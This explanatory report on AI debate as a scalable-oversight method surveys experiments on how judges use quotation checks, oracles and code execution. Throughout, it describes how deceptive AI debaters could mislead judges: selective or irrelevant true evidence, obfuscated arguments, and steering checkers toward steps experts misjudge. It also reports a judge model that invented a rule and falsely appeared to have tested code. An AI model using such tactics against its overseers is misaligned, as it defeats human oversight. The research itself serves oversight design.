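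Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this kind of difference, because a debate whose result depends heavily on speaking order is probably not a reliable way to find the truth. But in this experiment, the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and those last two may have been harder to solve.

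AI judges may be vulnerable too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that AI systems often accepted rumours based on posts that were each true but didn't together establish the rumour. Reviewing the same evidence again corrected only some of the errors.

### Debating whether the facts support the answer

Barnes and Christiano's revised rules address arguments that are misleading overall even though every claim in them is correct. An honest debater who must dispute one of those claims has no false one to choose. So the rules add to every argument the question of whose answer is better, given the smaller answers in that round. A debater can accept all the smaller answers and dispute the answer to this question instead.

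This works well for the patch that moves appointments to 1 March. Bob accepts everything Alice said about crashes and chooses the extra question. He argues that a calendar which saves an appointment on the wrong day doesn't handle 29 February properly. Alice then has to either falsely deny that the patch does this or argue that it doesn't matter, which the judge can assess without reading any code. Bob succeeds because he can state the missing fact in a sentence and the judge can easily see why it matters.

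It doesn't help Alice when she can show only six of the ten places. If Bob asks whether six working places prove that the patch works, the judge should say no. That answer is correct, but the patch does work, so Alice still loses even though she is honest.

Restricting debaters to facts that the judge can check leaves an honest debater short of time, so Alice needs permission to make a larger claim. Kovařík and Carey suggest letting debaters make high-level claims that an opponent can try to refute. Alice could then say that all ten places are right, and Bob would have to name one that isn't. This takes one turn instead of ten. But if Bob names none, the judge has to accept a claim about ten places after seeing few or none of them, and so relies on unchallenged claims again.

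A judge may also lack the knowledge to decide what is relevant. In the iceberg debate, Alice and Bob might agree on the volume of the ice and the size of the air bubble. A judge who doesn't know how floating objects displace water can't tell whether those facts settle what happens to the water level, so the debate about relevance becomes another debate about physics. Kovařík and Carey similarly warn that a separate debate on whether a debater is arguing fairly could sometimes be harder to judge than the original question.

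The extra question doesn't help with obfuscated arguments either, because Bob can't tell which inference fails.

A debater could abuse the extra question by accepting every fact and always denying that the facts support the conclusion. The judge can overrule the debater when the inference is obvious, but otherwise has to hear the dispute, and the debaters can use the same manipulative styles in that round. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that makes them consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before deciding, but they haven't tested whether it would reduce the shift they found.

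If Bob can name a date that the patch handles wrongly, he can avoid much of this argument, because the judge doesn't need to decide how strongly the agreed facts support the patch. In the three pairings of models where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, critics gave judges concrete reasons to reject wrong answers, such as an input on which the code failed. Judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only the model that proposed the answer. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

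## Do checks outside the debate give the judge firmer ground?

When Bob names a date that the patch handles wrongly, someone can confirm the error by running the program on that date. This is an outside check, which tests a claim without relying on either debater's word. Looking up a quotation and asking an expert who has no stake in the debate are also outside checks.

The strength of agreement as evidence depends on how often the opponent catches false claims and whether it gains by objecting, while the strength of a check depends on how often the checker is wrong. If a checker passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent challenges 40% of false claims. At that rate, the opponent's silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

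A check can also outweigh the debaters' agreement. Suppose the judge considers a claim 91% likely to be true after both debaters accept it, but the claim then fails the check. The odds drop from about 10 to 1 in favour to about 2 to 1 against, which makes the claim about 34% likely to be true. Someone should look at it again before the judge relies on it.

### Quotations from a story

Some of the best-known debate experiments relied on a very simple check of quotations. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people to judge debates about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could read the whole story. One argued for the right answer to a question about it and the other for a wrong answer. Each turn could include up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software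 highlighted so the judge knew the words were genuine. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so a turn could quote less than 1% of a typical story.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. The advisers revealed more of the story, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% in debates, so the amount of genuine text can't explain why judges did better in debates.

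Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone adviser's claims have little credibility by themselves, so the adviser has to rely on quotations, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it. If they are right, these judges relied on unchallenged claims as well as verified ones. The experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% of the time with a single AI adviser. The AI debaters used the quotation tool poorly, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the human debaters.

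AI debaters did better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used questions from the same collection. The models generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
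|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Their software searched the story for each quotation and marked it as verified if the words matched. To see how much this mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates for AI judges in which the debaters could argue but not quote. The judges became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When the debaters could quote but not argue, the judges were more accurate than in ordinary debates, which allowed both, because the arguments had helped the debater with the wrong answer.

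Marking quotations as verified works only if judges heed the marks. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adds a warning to the judge's instructions that words in ordinary quotation marks also count as unverified.

### What a matching quotation leaves open

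A match proves only that the quoted words appear in the story. If a character says "I never left the ship", the software can confirm that the sentence is there, but the character may be lying. The opponent can expose the lie by quoting a later page, if it notices the lie.

The debater with the right answer often fails to quote the passage that matters. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have proved its case or refuted its opponent. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem in 46% of the mistaken verdicts in debates between humans. The quotation checks were reliable in these cases, but they covered only the passages that the debaters quoted.

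Some claims can't be supported by a quotation. Suppose Alice says that nobody in the story mentions the captain's brother. Bob could refute this by quoting one sentence, but Alice would need the whole book to prove it. A judge who sees only short extracts has to rely on Bob's failure to produce a counterexample, which means relying on a claim because it went unchallenged.

With the calendar patch, Alice might quote a line from the test log that reads "212 passed". Software can confirm that the log contains those words, but not that the log came from the final version of the patch. Rerunning the tests on that version would show whether they pass, but someone would still have to read them to find out whether any of them uses 29 February. The evidence base should therefore record exactly what the check established, such as "the 212 existing tests pass on the final version", and leave the debaters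 to argue about whether the patch works.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates where the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. They write that without it, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Their debaters also often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, so the researchers picked fairly plausible wrong answers and rewrote the prompts to discourage conceding. A model that had learned to deceive might choose misleading quotations more skilfully than these debaters did.

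### Checking only the disputed step

Software can easily look up a quotation, but many claims need a human expert. In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol, Alice writes out all her reasoning and Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong. The theory behind it concerns how few expert judgements a debate might need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the expert as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The oracle can also represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

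Complexity theorists already knew how a weak checker could verify the work of a single powerful, untrustworthy prover. Those methods need a precise mathematical description of the task, and the general theorems behind them are false when the computation consults a black box such as human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by making two provers compete.

If Bob disputes step 40 of a 1,000-step argument and the expert finds that step sound, Alice wins. The expert has checked only one step, and the judge accepts the other 999 because Bob wanted to win and chose to attack step 40 instead. The check makes his silence about the other steps much stronger evidence that they are sound, because if he had known that one was false, he could have named it and won without having to persuade anybody. This protection depends on Bob being able to find the false step, and he can't when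 the argument is obfuscated.

After training, the method relies even more on Bob's silence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the two models still debate when someone uses the system, but without any human judgements. The user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

The number of expert judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. One judgement is enough if every question has a definite answer. But if experts disagree, as they might about a study in the caffeine example, the judge has to poll them to test Alice's estimate of what share would see a flaw.

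The precision needed depends on a quantity K, which measures how far errors in individual judgements can shift the final result. When K is 1, changing the probability of every judgement by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point. Even then, the protocol rejects Alice's estimate if it differs from the poll by 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. An ordinary opinion poll would need about 260,000 answers to measure a 75% share with that margin of error, and the formula in the proof gives about 20 million. The number grows with the square of K, so a K of 10 requires 100 times as many. A practical version would have to accept a much rougher poll and a weaker guarantee.

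### A few questions about invented worlds

A judge who can make only a few checks may do worse than one who makes none. In 2026, a researcher tested this with 106 questions about three fictional continents, using page-long descriptions written by an AI model. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival. The right answer was that the blockade had strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron while its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was that the blockade had weakened the Compact by cutting off its tin and forcing it to develop an inferior substitute.

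Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The researcher ran three debates on each question, 318 in total. One judge was another copy of the same model, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Neither judge could read the description, but after the debate they could ask an oracle whether the text supported particular statements the debaters had made. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that could read the description and answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

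The table shows how often the deceptive debater won.

| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates only) | not tested |

The 70B judge gave 6 wrong verdicts when it asked the oracle no questions and 28 when it asked one. The researcher read debates that a judge had got right without the oracle and wrong with it, and found two main causes of the errors.

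About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes began when the oracle rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid, but not whether there was a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which counted against the honest debater.

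About 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes had the other cause. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the deceptive debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this debater had the better case. In the blockade debate, for example, the judge might ask whether the Compact had lost its tin. A "yes" would fit both answers, since losing its tin led the Compact to develop iron. A more accurate oracle would prevent many mistakes of the first kind, but even a perfect oracle wouldn't prevent these, because the statements it confirms are true.

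The 70B judge also seems to have given the oracle's answers too much weight. Suppose a judge is 98% sure that Alice is the honest debater, and the oracle rejects one of her statements. Suppose the oracle rejects 50% of deceptive debaters' statements and, because of loose wording, 10% of honest debaters' statements. A rejection is then five times as likely if Alice is deceptive, so the odds that she is honest fall from 49 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The judge should still be about 91% sure that she is honest, and should not change its verdict because of that one answer.

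The design limits what we can conclude about checking in general. The 70B judge was right 98% of the time with no access to the facts, so checks could barely improve its accuracy. The debaters may have been easy to tell apart. In the blockade example, the right answer includes precise figures and the wrong one has none, so a judge could do well by picking the more specific answer. The researcher reported no test in which judges saw only the two answers, which would have shown how often they could guess correctly without the debate. The debaters also had no training to win debates.

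The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence too. A judge who was wrong 1.9% of the time would have about a 47% chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates, so the result can't show that 20 questions are better than none. It is, however, consistent with the harm disappearing once the judge can check most of what the debaters say.

### Judges who stopped checking

In the story debates, the judge could not see the evidence. With computer code or a logic puzzle, the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and must decide whether to check the answer. Elasky and colleagues studied this with 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. The researchers used known solutions or tests to see whether each verdict was right.

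They compared debate with advice from the model that had proposed the answer. The gains below are in percentage points of macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the correct verdict had done some working of their own, according to a review of their written reasoning.

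| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, one adviser | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | -0.2 | 67% | 53% |

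The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better with a single adviser. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but the last two pairings still stand out because they showed no clear gain and checking dropped.

Elasky and colleagues describe a case in which the judge checked a critic's objection and correctly rejected a program. The task was to construct a tree, a branching diagram with n points, whose branch sizes add up to a given number s. The sum is smallest when every other point hangs directly from the root. The root's branch then contains all n points and each of the other n - 1 branches contains one, for a total of 2n - 1. The proposed program rejected s only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the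 program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and named a case where the program would fail. The judge worked out the minimum again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum has to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In a failed case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but the row for n = 0 relied on a special rule that the judge had invented and that wasn't in the code. The judge confidently dismissed the objection. A reader who saw only the table might think that somebody had tested the program. Running the program once with n = 0 would have shown the error.

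These two cases show why a claim shouldn't enter the evidence base just because the judge says it has checked it. Whoever runs the debate can execute the code and record the output for the judge to reason from. Elasky and colleagues also recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate for a new kind of task. Developers would use questions with known answers to test whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does, and read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims.

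### When both sides can cite a source

A program gives the same output whoever runs it, but sources can contradict each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged whether claims were true after reading either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or advice from one copy, and could ask the AI questions between rounds.

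Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong side half the time, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference was largest among people with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and about 56% of the time after hearing one adviser. Sceptical participants were right 69.0% of the time after a debate and 64.3% after hearing one adviser, a gap that could be due to chance.

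The debaters could cite web pages, but this gave judges much less protection than the highlighted quotations in the story experiments. For each claim, the researchers collected pages supporting the true version and pages supporting the false one, and gave the AI both. They also had GPT-4o expand the short extracts from the search results. The judges couldn't open any of the pages. Even if software had confirmed that every cited page said what the debater claimed, both debaters could have passed, because some pages did support the false version.

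Debate helped anyway, perhaps because each side could present evidence that conflicted with the other's. About 30% of verdicts after a debate were still wrong. Every debate included sources, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the citations themselves made judges more accurate.

The people running a debate could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand which sources count. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' caffeine example, the researcher's instructions admit only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks. Bob can then challenge a study for lasting only four weeks, and anyone can settle the point by reading the study. But the debate won't test the premise that six weeks is a sensible minimum.

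### Which claims to check, and who chooses

A judge who can run only a few checks should choose ones whose results could change the verdict. For the calendar patch, Alice might ask the judge to confirm that her code has no spelling mistakes, while Bob asks for a test with 29 February 2028. If both debaters expect the same result from the spelling check, it can't help the judge choose between them. Alice expects the date test to pass and Bob expects it to fail, so the result will count against one of them.

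Before running a check, the judge can ask each debater to predict the result and say what would follow if the prediction were wrong. This would expose many true but irrelevant claims, because a debater would have to admit that the result would not affect the argument. It would also show when the two sides understand the question differently, as the oracle and the honest debater did with "without dispute". Nobody tested this in the experiments described here.

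It also matters who picks the claim to check. Suppose Alice's argument contains twenty claims, one of them false. If she picks, she'll pick a true one. A random pick finds the false one 5% of the time. An honest Bob finds it every time if he knows where the error is, but does no better than random if he knows only that something is wrong. With a single check, it is therefore best to let the opponent pick when he knows where the error is.

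But Bob's choices can't reveal mistakes that he shares with Alice. If both think 29 February 2100 is a real date, he has no reason to ask for a check. Some checks must therefore cover claims that both debaters accept, chosen at random or because the verdict depends on them. In the earlier example of ten independent claims that are each 91% likely, confirming five with a reliable checker would raise the chance that all ten are true from about 39% to 0.91^5, or about 62%. Confirming all ten would remove the need to rely on agreement, but a judge who could do that for every debate would have little need for debaters.

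Checks should also come early enough for the debaters to reply. The judges in the fictional-worlds experiment questioned the oracle after the debate, so the honest debater couldn't explain that the text didn't address a disputed point. The evidence on whether replies help is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to verdicts. But Kenton and colleagues found, in a training experiment with a deliberately weakened judge, that letting Alice answer Bob's criticism raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. Neither study tested replies to the result of a check.

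### When the checker is wrong

A checker that is right 99% of the time can still be unreliable in a debate, because debaters can choose what it checks. Suppose Alice is honest, her argument has 1,000 steps, and human experts would misjudge 1% of such steps. If the judge picks one step at random, an expert will wrongly reject it at most 1% of the time. But a deceptive Bob can look for a true step that experts would reject. If the experts' errors are independent across steps, the chance that the argument contains at least one such step is more than 99.99%. Bob can therefore beat almost any honest argument of that length if he can predict where experts go wrong.

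The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues can handle experts who disagree, since it asks what share of them would give a certain answer. It can't handle questions that most experts get wrong, which the paper leaves as an open problem. Li and colleagues use a similar framework, in which human judgement is a function that gives one fixed answer to each question. The protocol is meant to work out what follows from those answers, so a widespread human mistake counts as a correct input.

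A second checker could help if it made different mistakes from the first. If each wrongly rejects 1% of true steps, independently of the other, both will wrongly reject the same true step only about once in 10,000. A 1,000-step argument would then have about a 10% chance of containing a true step that both reject. But if Alice loses only when both checkers reject a step, a deceptive Alice needs to fool only one of them to avoid losing on a false step. Sending disagreements to a slower, more careful check would be safer. The oracle in the fictional-worlds experiment was another copy of the debaters' model, so it is a poor example of an independent second opinion.

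Automatic checks can be systematically wrong too, since a badly chosen test gives the same misleading result every time. A check on a final answer can also miss bad reasoning. In pilot debates about competition mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could correctly show that a step was wrong, but the judge learned little from this about whether the answer was wrong.

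Debate can sometimes help correct an outside check. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the debaters' arguments exposed cases where the tests didn't match the written instructions. The researchers used these arguments to audit the tests and build a corrected version. A judge who treated every test result as final would have had no reason to look for those errors.
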